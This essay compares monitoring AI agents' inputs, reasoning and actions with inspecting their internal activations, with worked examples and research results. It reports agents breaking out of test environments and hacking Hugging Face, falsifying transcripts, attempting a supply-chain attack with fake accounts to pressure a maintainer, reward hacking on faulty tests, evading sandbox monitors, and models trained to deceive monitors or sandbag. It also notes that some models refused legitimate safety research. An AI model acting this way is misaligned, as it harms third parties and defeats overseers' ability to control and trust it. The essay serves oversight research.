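# Inspecting the internal computations of AI agents versus monitoring their inputs and outputs

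## What can be observed of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it reads about its situation, writes, uses tools and reads the results. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function trained on text to predict what comes next. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the reasoning part of a larger system, in which other parts prepare its input and carry out its decisions through outside software. Coding assistants are the most familiar example. Early ones completed a line of code or answered a question about a pasted snippet, while current ones search a whole code base, plan a change across several files and run the result on the user's computer.

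Input-output monitoring, or black-box monitoring, covers what goes into an AI agent's model and what comes out: prompts, tool results, written reasoning, messages, code and actions. Internal inspection, or white-box monitoring, covers the numbers the model computes in between, and includes changing those numbers to see what happens. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists four places to look: internal activations, the model's "thinking" text, its actions on the outside world, and the messages that agents send one another. Only the activations require internal inspection, because the other three are outputs.

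### One cycle of a coding agent

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a short run in the documentation for its agent software. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", which is a file of login code. The model first asks to run the tests, and three fail. It opens the file and its tests, edits the file, and asks to run the tests again. All three pass, and the model writes a one-line report with no further request, which ends the run. The model acts on the computer only by writing requests. Ordinary software executes them and adds the results to the model's next input.

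When the model chooses a repair, its input contains the standing instructions, the list of tools, the user's request, the contents of the two files and the record of the three test failures. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one, and every new request repeats the history so far with the latest result at the end. An outside monitor can read nearly all of this. However, when the history grows too long, OpenAI's server supplies a shorter replacement that includes an encrypted item, which the user's machine stores but cannot read.

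The network then turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. The list for the word "expiry" at first encodes only the word itself, but later layers can add information about which function the word appears in and which test failed. The numbers in these intermediate lists are called activations. Researchers index the lists by layer and position in the text. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), for example, uses the symbol h with a subscript for each. The network uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A hypothetical model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per list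 would produce 480,000 activations for each token, and nearly five billion over a run of 10,000 tokens.

None of this reaches an outside monitor. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that define the model, can run it and record every activation. But a recording alone explains very little. Anthropic describes the strategies in these computations as inscrutable even to the model's developers. Interpreting the computations takes further tools. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect one property from activations. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple probes have begun to appear in production systems, while more advanced methods remain experimental.

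The first tokens a model produces may be written reasoning, the step-by-step text that comes before its answer or action. For example, it might write that the expiry check is off by one day, so the comparison should change. How much of this text an outside monitor sees depends on its access. The developer can read all of it. A customer often cannot, and in Bolin's example the user's machine receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version of the original. Someone with the weights can read both the text and the activations behind each word.

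The agent next requests an edit, giving a file name and some new code. The surrounding software can pause before making the edit, and Anthropic's version lets a developer install a check that inspects each request and can block it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes adding an internal check at this point, which would compare what the task requires, what the model's activations indicate and what the software does. If these don't match, a risky action could go to a human for approval.

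Human code reviewers usually see less than either kind of monitor, because they see only the "diff", the list of changed lines. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent assigned to speed up a product catalogue. The agent puts a database query in a part of the program where the architecture forbids one. The code runs faster, passes its tests and looks harmless line by line, but the agent's recorded reasoning includes the plan to query the database directly for speed.

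In the login example, the software now runs the tests and adds the result to the model's input, and the next cycle starts. An outside monitor can observe the same three passing tests that the model receives, but not how the network represents them internally, for instance as a finished repair or merely as a satisfied test. The network's activations might encode that distinction, but that would not mean anyone could read it from them reliably.

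Few people have the access needed to inspect an AI agent's internal computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access to weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how the output would change if each internal number changed slightly. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its training data and internal test results. Developers have all three kinds of access to their own models. Customers of closed models such as Claude or Gemini don't have the weights, as *Nautilus Compass* (2026) points out. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients.

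### Why written reasoning counts as output

A model's written reasoning, usually called its chain of thought, belongs with its outputs, although it looks like a view of the computation. The model produces it one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process forces the words to match the activations that produced them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where they don't match. In one, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found something like a lookup table inside the network, with components that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside others that do actual addition. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The model gave this account afterwards and on request, so the case is only indirect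 evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it acts.

In a second case, a model solving a triangle problem writes in its working that the longest side is 16, when the correct value is 13. A few lines later it uses 13 and reaches the correct perimeter, without mentioning the error. Anyone who followed the written steps literally would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the computation without writing it down. A careful reader can catch this from the text alone, whereas finding the lookup table in the addition example took white-box access because it left no trace in the text.

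Barez and colleagues consider some of these gaps worse than others. They call reasoning that leaves out an internal shortcut "lossy, not false", and still useful if someone validates it. They reserve "actively misleading" for reasoning that presents a decision process other than the real one, as when a model that has seen a hint works backwards from the hinted answer and presents the result as a derivation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes the milder view further, and argues that any explanation in words compresses what it explains, so it will omit some influences, but this need not make the rest untrue.

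The written reasoning is also part of how the model computes its answer. Once the model has written "the expiry check is off by one day", those words are part of its input, and every later token depends on them. On a long problem, a model can use this text much as a person uses scratch paper. This is partly why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, while granting that some misbehaviour will escape notice. Written reasoning is often good evidence about the computation, but an overseer has to test it as they would any other statement.

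### Three uses of oversight, and three questions

Overseers examine agents at different times and for different purposes. An audit takes place before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models, one of them a pre-release version, often refused to engage with safety-related work. Auditors have time to repeat a scenario, vary it, and inspect activations if the developer lets them. However, test conditions differ from real use, and a model may detect the difference.

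Monitoring happens while the agent is in use, and it has to be fast and cheap to run. A common practice now is to use a second language model as the monitor, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), such monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers use internally. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* (miclchen) summarises one that OpenAI described in March 2026. It covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and read everything in each session, including the reasoning, messages, tool calls and tool outputs, within 30 minutes of the session's end. That is quick enough to find an intrusion the same day, but stopping the action itself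 would take a check before it runs.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the evidence available to the outside investigators, who came from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's report does not mention activations, and the investigators could not query the main model.

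In principle, an investigator can recompute an agent's activations long after a run, because the same text fed through the same weights produces very nearly the same numbers. To do this, the investigator needs access to the weights, which someone must have kept, and an accurate transcript, since activations recomputed from a falsified one would not match those of the actual run.

All of these uses raise three questions that are easy to confuse: what the agent did, how it computed what to do, and what it was trying to achieve. For the login repair, the logs show what the model did. It changed a comparison in one file and ran the tests twice. Only internal inspection can directly address how the model computed that change, including which activations led the network to that line.

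The third is about the agent's objective, the outcome that best explains its choices across situations, including ones nobody has tested. Suppose two agents submit the same one-character fix, but one's objective is working login code and the other's is passing tests. Nothing in this run distinguishes them, because the correct fix achieves both objectives. They would behave differently if a test were faulty, and the second agent might then write code that passes the test but locks out real users. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task.

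Definitions of monitorability differ in how many of these questions they cover. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended, which extends towards the third question. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses an earlier definition that is limited to particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm.

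### How to score a monitor

Monitors usually output a score, whatever data they receive. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) are language models that receive an agent's user queries, tool calls and tool outputs, with its reasoning removed, and return a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A probe on activations also returns a score, so outside and inside methods can be compared on the same scale.

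Someone then has to choose a cut-off score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The scores below are invented.

| Invented example | Suspicion scores | Flagged at 3 or above | Flagged at 6 or above | Flagged at 9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 harmful runs | 9, 7, 6, 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
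| 5 harmless runs | 8, 4, 2, 2, 1 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With the cut-off at 6, the detection rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Lowering it to 3 catches every harmful run but flags two of the five harmless ones. Raising it to 9 eliminates the false alarms but misses three of the four harmful runs.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the monitor ranks cases, without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The table has four harmful runs and five harmless ones, which make 20 pairs. The harmful run that scored 9 scored higher than all five harmless runs, those that scored 7 and 6 scored higher than four each, and the one that scored 3 scored higher than three. That makes 16 of 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.8. Guessing would give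 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

An AUROC of 0.8 can make a monitor sound more useful than it is, because harmful runs are rare in practice. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions a day and 20 of them are harmful. At the cut-off of 6, the invented monitor would catch about 15 of the 20 and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* treats high false-alarm rates as impractical because they would overwhelm the more resource-intensive oversight that has to follow up each alarm. For a monitor that runs all day, the useful figure is therefore the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle, which can differ widely between two monitors with the same AUROC.

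## The case for monitoring what agents are given, write and do

Supporters of input-output monitoring point out that an agent can delete a file or break into a website only through a written request, which a monitor can read before it is carried out. UK AISI describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review. Monitoring doesn't require knowing how the network arrived at the request. If a coding agent tries to delete a customer database, a check can block the deletion whether the agent misread its instructions or obeyed a malicious web page.

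Blocking an agent's action can also take little human effort. The previous section assumed that someone has to follow up each of the 20,000 false alarms a day. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the software discards the flagged action and has the model try again.

Actions are often ambiguous, though. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to make a failing test suite pass. It runs a command that comments out line 22 of the test file, so the computer skips that line, and then reruns the tests. This could be a quick experiment to locate the fault, or the agent could have disabled a check it couldn't satisfy. The command is the same in both cases, which is the main reason to also read what the agent writes about why it acts.

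### Why hard tasks put reasoning into text

The best-known argument for reading an agent's reasoning is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and other organisations. The argument starts from the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. When a transformer produces a token, information moves through its layers from first to last, so a late layer cannot send a result back to an early one. Writing tokens gets around this limit, because the model processes each written token from the first layer up when it produces the next one.

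This limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing anything. The hypothetical model in the previous section has 60 layers, so it can make at most 60 updates in a row between reading its input and writing a token. A calculation that needs 600 updates, each building on the last, would require the model to write at least nine intermediate tokens.

The paper calls this the necessity to think out loud. It predicts that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, will take long planning, some of which should appear in text. Models tend to use words as people do, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they learn to reason at length, though a model could in principle use words with private meanings that a person couldn't understand. The paper also describes a propensity to think out loud,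 meaning that models often write out reasoning they could have managed without. It describes this propensity as less dependable, because a model that became aware of a monitor might stop.

A reasoning model might write down something incriminating because developers usually reward it for its final answer and leave its reasoning ungraded. A stated intention to cheat would lower the model's reward if it appeared in the answer, but it can remain in the reasoning. The paper gives "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples of what models have written before misbehaving.

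The paper acknowledges gaps in this argument. A model has to write out some of its reasoning on a hard task, but it may write only the harmless part and do the rest in its activations. Some dangerous actions also take very little reasoning. For example, an agent with permission to make payments could send money to the wrong account in a single step. Harmless-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence of safety on any task that the model could have done without writing its reasoning out.

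A post announcing *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes chain-of-thought monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not scale to superintelligence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends the method on behalf of the AI industry but calls it fragile. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties the method depends on are already weakening.

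### What reading the reasons adds

Early evidence came from Baker and colleagues, who in 2025 used a weaker model to monitor a coding agent for reward hacking. According to Bobadilla and colleagues, the monitor did far better when it read the agent's reasoning than when it read only the actions.

Their own experiment is a newer comparison. They modified the software around a coding agent so that it runs a command only after the model declares what kind of act it is, such as collecting information or changing the code, and gives a reason. These reasons resemble a model's private reasoning, but they are short statements written for the record and may be less candid. The researchers then gave two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, 206 programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification. A program that follows the specification cannot pass, so the right response is to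 report the faulty test.

The models cheated in 49 of the 400 runs they completed. Two people read the reasons the models declared and found the cheat plainly stated in 44 of the 49 runs (90%). One model wrote that it would "replace the incorrect formula with a hardcoded lookup table" of the values the tests expected. An automatic checker, which compared each command's declared type with its effect on the files, found a contradiction in only three runs, all among the 44.

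The comparison overstates the advantage of reading the reasons. In 33 of the 49 runs the model had tailored its code to the faulty test, always through editing tools, for which the software assigns the type itself. The checker therefore had no declaration from the model to contradict, but a language model reading the same edits might well have spotted the cheat. The two readers also looked only at runs already known to involve cheating, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. Still, the models mostly wrote down what they were doing, without being asked to confess. In the five runs where they didn't, the reasons were vague or described only the problem, for example that a test expected the wrong value.

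An AISI test shows how much a monitor can miss when it reads only an agent's actions. Models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the least protected sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

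That percentage leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused about as often in this sandbox as in the others, roughly one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that took the most complex actions. The report gives no matching figure for a monitor that also read the reasoning, so the test shows a weakness in reading actions alone but not how much reading the reasoning would have helped.

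### OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's systems on July 11, so the page would have gone out by about July 10. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19.

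This claim is retrospective, since the monitor was not running during the incident. OpenAI's reasoning monitors then mainly covered its internal coding agents, and the company extended them to training and evaluation runs afterward. It also revised them after learning what this attack looked like. The report gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless runs would also have alerted the team.

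The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR (2026) documents agents' reasons for joining the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI describes its models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automatic graders.

However, monitoring actions alone might have been enough. OpenAI's coding product has a review mode in which a second model checks any request that needs elevated permissions. OpenAI applied this mode to some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is stronger evidence for monitoring inputs and outputs in general than for reading the agent's reasoning in particular.

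OpenAI had also received alarms before the breach. On June 27 a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' activity had made an internal server unavailable, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. The responders took the server offline and fixed several weaknesses. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams that are paged must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

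### Evidence that other people can check

An engineer, a lawyer and a journalist can all read an agent's requests and reasoning and argue about what they mean, but few people can obtain or interpret its activations. In the EPISTEME experiment, the two readers agreed on 46 of the 49 runs before discussing any of them. Bobadilla and colleagues note that regulated industries such as aviation and medical devices expect a record of each action and the reason for it. A court deciding who was responsible for damage to a system could weigh such a record much as it weighs emails and server logs.

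Monitoring only works if the agent can't alter the record. The EPISTEME software stores its journal where the agent can't reach it, and lists each reason the agent gives alongside the changes the software itself observed. The agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of some transcripts, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

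Companies can also search very large amounts of text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs that the company's models had reached the internet during tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four break-ins to outside systems that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four, because it missed a set of runs that turned out to have internet access.

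Outside organisations can use these methods without a model's weights. The EPISTEME software, for example, works with any model available through a widely used programming interface. But these organisations still depend on developers for access to the model's full reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* does not recommend publishing the reasoning to everyone, because companies would then come under pressure to train it to look safe, which would make it less informative.

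### Replaying an incident to test its causes

A log records what an agent did and wrote, but not necessarily why it acted. Outside overseers can investigate why by changing the agent's input and measuring whether its behaviour changes. AISI did this after an incident in its own testing in July 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer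 into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI knows of no real-world harm that resulted.

The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that it mistook real people for simulated ones. If so, good evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary, and the researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns,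 while a simulator with no internet access made up realistic tool results. The researchers ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to 16. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. Continuing includes preparing a further harmful action as well as carrying one out. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop from 25 of 25 is too large to be chance.

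So the innocent explanation fails for these replays, because the model kept attacking in situations where it could say, when asked, that the target was real. An explicit prohibition had much more effect than evidence about who would be hurt. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. For three of them, the gap between what they said and what they did nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

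The model's explanations suggest a motive. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although human programmers use such assistants too. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, although that was the actual year. Every invalid argument pointed towards the maintainer being simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. Random error or lack of ability would not easily produce that pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

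They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect. They had no details of how Anthropic trained the model, and much of the analysis relies on the model's own words, which they couldn't verify. The model may also apply its safety training better when answering a question than in the middle of a long task. The replays show which changes to the input stopped the attack, but more than one explanation of why it happened remains possible.

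The researchers also built 100 other simulated hacking exercises and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They then read the reasoning from the runs in which a model held back.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
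| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, so a monitor that counted only attempted deliveries would rate them equally safe. Their reasoning suggests they are not, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it expected the attack to fail, and might go ahead in an easier setting. Opus 5.5's restraint is also hard to interpret, because the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and may have behaved better as a result. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

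Reasoning like Mythos 5's can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic examined a similar incident in its own evaluations and concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the reasoning made the attack look legitimate. To catch such a case, a monitor would have to compare the agent's reasons with the evidence the agent had seen, as the researchers did when they listed the invalid arguments.

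## The case for inspecting internal computations, alone or as one layer

Supporters of internal inspection see misleading reasoning like Mythos 5's as one case of a general problem. A dangerous model that is waiting for a better opportunity can produce the same text and actions as a harmless one. Until that opportunity comes, the two may differ only in their weights and activations.

The Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, makes this case in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). The team worries that a model could become deceptive, fool its safety testers, and then do harm in use, for instance by poisoning the training data of later models. A reliable lie detector would expose the model during testing, so its developers could change the training and test again before release, as engineers do with other faults.

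### Models built to fool a monitor

FAR.AI deliberately trained faults into three models to demonstrate how outside monitoring can fail. One acts as a safety monitor and classifies nearly every transcript correctly. But when a transcript of its own output contains help with bioweapons, it always labels the transcript safe. Nothing in the transcript states its origin, so the model must be recognising its own writing.

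Another model got a simple programming problem with a single test case. It wrote code that worked only for that case, then argued that a general solution was unnecessary. A weak monitor, Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, accepted this even after an explicit warning about the trick.

The last model always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers a physics question. It convincingly denies this habit when a monitor asks about it, but admits it to anyone who supplies a password. Because the model can describe the habit, FAR.AI treats the denial as deception rather than ignorance.

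A developer could guard against each of these faults from outside. It could use a different or stronger model as the monitor. The physics model acts on its secret in every physics answer, so someone who compared a hundred of those with a hundred history answers would probably notice the word. None of the three models covers the hard case, which is a goal the model has not yet acted on.

Contests provide less artificial evidence. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran, teams looked for misbehaviour hidden in a model, and the team with only black-box access failed to find it. FAR.AI asked a team to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, and the team couldn't tell using only black-box methods.

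### Why a lie might be visible inside

A model could learn to answer "No" by reflex whenever someone asks if it is misaligned. Lying only when it expects to get away with it is more demanding, because the model has to keep track of the truth, the false story, and which one the listener believes. FAR.AI argues that this probably requires a strong and consistent internal representation of the deception, which a probe could learn to detect.

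A probe also doesn't need the model's cooperation. FAR.AI suggests that a tester could even write the model's answer for it. The tester would ask whether the model has answered everything as the user would expect if they had full information, fill in "yes", and check whether the probe detects a lie in the activations. Nobody yet knows whether this is practical.

Probes are simple, which is partly an advantage. A language model that monitors an agent has to be capable enough to follow the agent's work, so it may also be capable enough to collude with the agent or be persuaded by its arguments. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the agent's activations, so it has no goals the agent could appeal to and can't follow an argument.

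Because a probe is so simple, it detects only information that the network stores in a simple form. It can also learn the wrong property. If most of the lies in its training examples were long answers, it might learn to detect length instead of lying. FAR.AI acknowledges that language-model monitors may cope better with unfamiliar cases because they have broad knowledge of the world.

Models might also learn to evade probes. FAR.AI expects this to be harder than evading a monitor that reads text, because a model needs its internal representations to do its work and ordinary training puts less pressure on them than on its outputs. In its own training experiments, models evaded probes surprisingly little, although some earlier work suggested the opposite. FAR.AI recommends using both kinds of monitor, since probes take very little compute to run.

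### Reasoning that goes unwritten

The argument for reading an agent's reasoning depends on hard tasks forcing the agent to write that reasoning out. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team thinks this is becoming less true. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and use white-box monitoring.

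OpenAI expresses the same concern in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document it published with the model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, quotes the company as expecting "significantly reduced confidence" in its current monitors if the decline continues over future model generations. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

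Some of the reasoning that a model leaves out of its text can be recovered from its activations, though not all of it is necessarily readable there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The technique found reasoning and reactions that never appeared in the output. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Such a signal might distinguish the two agents that submitted the same login repair, if the one aiming only to pass the tests also represented what it was doing as cheating.

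### Models that notice a test and don't mention it

Inspection has already helped researchers find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which they call evaluation awareness. A model with this awareness may behave better in tests than in real use.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how a model's speculation about being tested affects its behavior. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning actions it tried to hide from its overseers. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The experiment changed text rather than activations, but ordinary customers cannot edit a closed model's reasoning.

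Reading a model's reasoning reveals that it suspects it is being tested only if the model writes that suspicion down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found written evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8% and, using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%. At those rates, a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed roughly eight cases out of nine.

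The 6.5% figure depends on the reliability of the tools used to produce it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool of this kind, which Anthropic used in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The tool also found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents equipped with the tool outperformed those using other methods.

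Steering, or changing a model's activations and observing what it does, provides stronger evidence than reading the activations alone. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour increased. This suggests that the models' good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test, while a reading could only suggest that they had recognised it. Because any disturbance might make a model behave worse, researchers also need to change the activations by the same amount in an unrelated direction before they can be confident in the result.

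Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own staff, including activations and a version of the model with its evaluation awareness suppressed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, adequate access for in-house evaluators already includes activations and gradients, where appropriate. Apollo, which would gain from wider access because it is an outside evaluator, suggests protecting trade secrets by running the evaluations in isolated environments.

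### What inspection adds after an incident

The AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, was one of the cases that drew Anthropic's interpretability team into forensic work. Lindsey writes that such investigations "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted".

AISI's replays left open whether the model represented the maintainer as a real person during the attack. The model could say that the maintainer was real when researchers asked it outside the attack, but it may not have been using that knowledge while attacking. Anthropic has the weights, so it can examine the activations when the model submits the malicious code. They might represent a real person coming to harm, a simulated character, or neither. A developer would respond differently to each, because a model that attacks someone it represents as real needs different training from one that does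 not represent whether the person is real.

Such a reading would still be less direct evidence of what caused the attack than the replay results, where adding an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks. Finding that the model represented the maintainer as simulated would only establish a correlation. To test whether that representation caused the attack, investigators would have to steer it towards "real" and see whether the attack stopped.

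Inspection seems to have played no part in the Hugging Face investigation. Henry found no mention of activations in OpenAI's report on the breach, and METR's report didn't mention them either. He concludes that the model "looked unreadable because it went unread", but grants that the tools for reading an episode like this are still at an early stage.

### Nanda's objection

Some supporters go further and argue that only interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, can reliably catch a deceptive model, because a capable enough deceiver could fool any outside test. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed in 2025 that outside tests can't rule out such a deceiver, but objected that interpretability can't either, so this failure isn't a reason to prefer one approach over the other. He is pessimistic that any method will provide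 reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

One of his reasons is that the tools are imperfect. Methods that break activations down into readable concepts leave part of the activations unexplained, and the label a researcher gives a concept may not quite match what the network uses it for.

Networks also store concepts in overlapping form, which researchers call superposition. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations. If the activations form a list of 8,000 numbers, only 8,000 directions can be fully independent. A large model probably represents far more concepts than that, which it can do by letting the directions overlap slightly.

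A faint signal can get lost when many other concepts are active, as a rough calculation shows. Two random directions in 8,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√8,000, or 0.011, where 1 means they are identical. One overlap of that size is harmless, but if 100 other concepts are active at full strength, their overlaps add up to noise of about √100 × 0.011, or 0.11. A sign of deception at a tenth of full strength would be no larger than that noise. Real models don't arrange concepts at random, so these figures are only illustrative.

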